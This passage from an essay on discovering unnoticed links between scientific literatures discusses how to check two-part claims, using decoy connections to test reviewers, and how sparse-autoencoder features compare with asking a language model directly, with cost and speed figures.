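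Both halves may be right and still not fit together. A might lower B by too little to matter, or the two papers might have measured different forms of the protein. Suppose each half has a 90% chance of being right and, if both are, there is a 50% chance that they fit together. Someone who counts only the two approvals would put the chance that the whole connection is right at 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, but it is about 40% (0.81 × 0.5).

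Specialists could reduce this risk by stating the conditions on their half of the connection. One would state how much A lowers B, in whom, at what dose and by which measurement, and the other how far B must fall before patients improve. A third person, or a program, could then compare the two statements without being an expert in either field. Mixing the candidates with false connections that look just as plausible, without telling reviewers which are which, would also help. If reviewers approve the false connections as often as the candidates, their approval is weak evidence that a candidate is real.

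The nine mathematicians who checked the unit distance proof had an easier task, because a proof contains everything needed to judge it and they could discuss how its parts fit together.

### Would it be simpler to ask?

Nobody appears to have published a case where researchers first found an unnoticed connection between two literatures by looking inside a general language model. The published successes concern headlines, political speeches, models' own behaviour, chess and biological sequences. A model did make the connection behind the unit distance proof, but it did so in written reasoning, which people could read without special tools.

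Asking a model also produces a written explanation of how A and C are related, often with reasons and references, whereas researchers have to interpret a feature themselves. Reasoning in writing lets models connect facts that they often fail to connect in a single pass. The strongest models are mostly closed, so outsiders can question them but can't inspect their activations.

As some evidence on the other side, HypotheSAEs produced more than twice as many significant hypotheses as HypoGeniC, the method closest to simply asking a model. It was also much cheaper. For the Congressional speeches, it took 18 minutes and cost $1.29, while HypoGeniC took more than nine hours and cost $11.02, despite using fewer than a fifth as many speeches. HypoGeniC takes longer and costs more because a language model has to read the text again for each hypothesis, while an autoencoder computes every feature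 of a text at once.

But HypoGeniC relied on GPT-4o-mini, and the task was to find patterns in large collections of short texts, which is hard for a model that can consider only a few examples at a time. On restaurant reviews, HypoGeniC's hypotheses predicted the ratings slightly better, though some of them mostly restated the rating, such as the one about expressing disappointment with the meal. We can't tell from these results which approach would find more connections between scientific papers, or how a current model would do if it could read hundreds of papers and reason about them for hours.

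Researchers can also combine the two approaches. A shared feature can suggest a pair of literatures that nobody would have thought to ask about, and a model can then read both and write out the argument. A researcher can then use the lens to check whether the bridging term in the argument affected the model's conclusion. The tools for each step already exist for open models.
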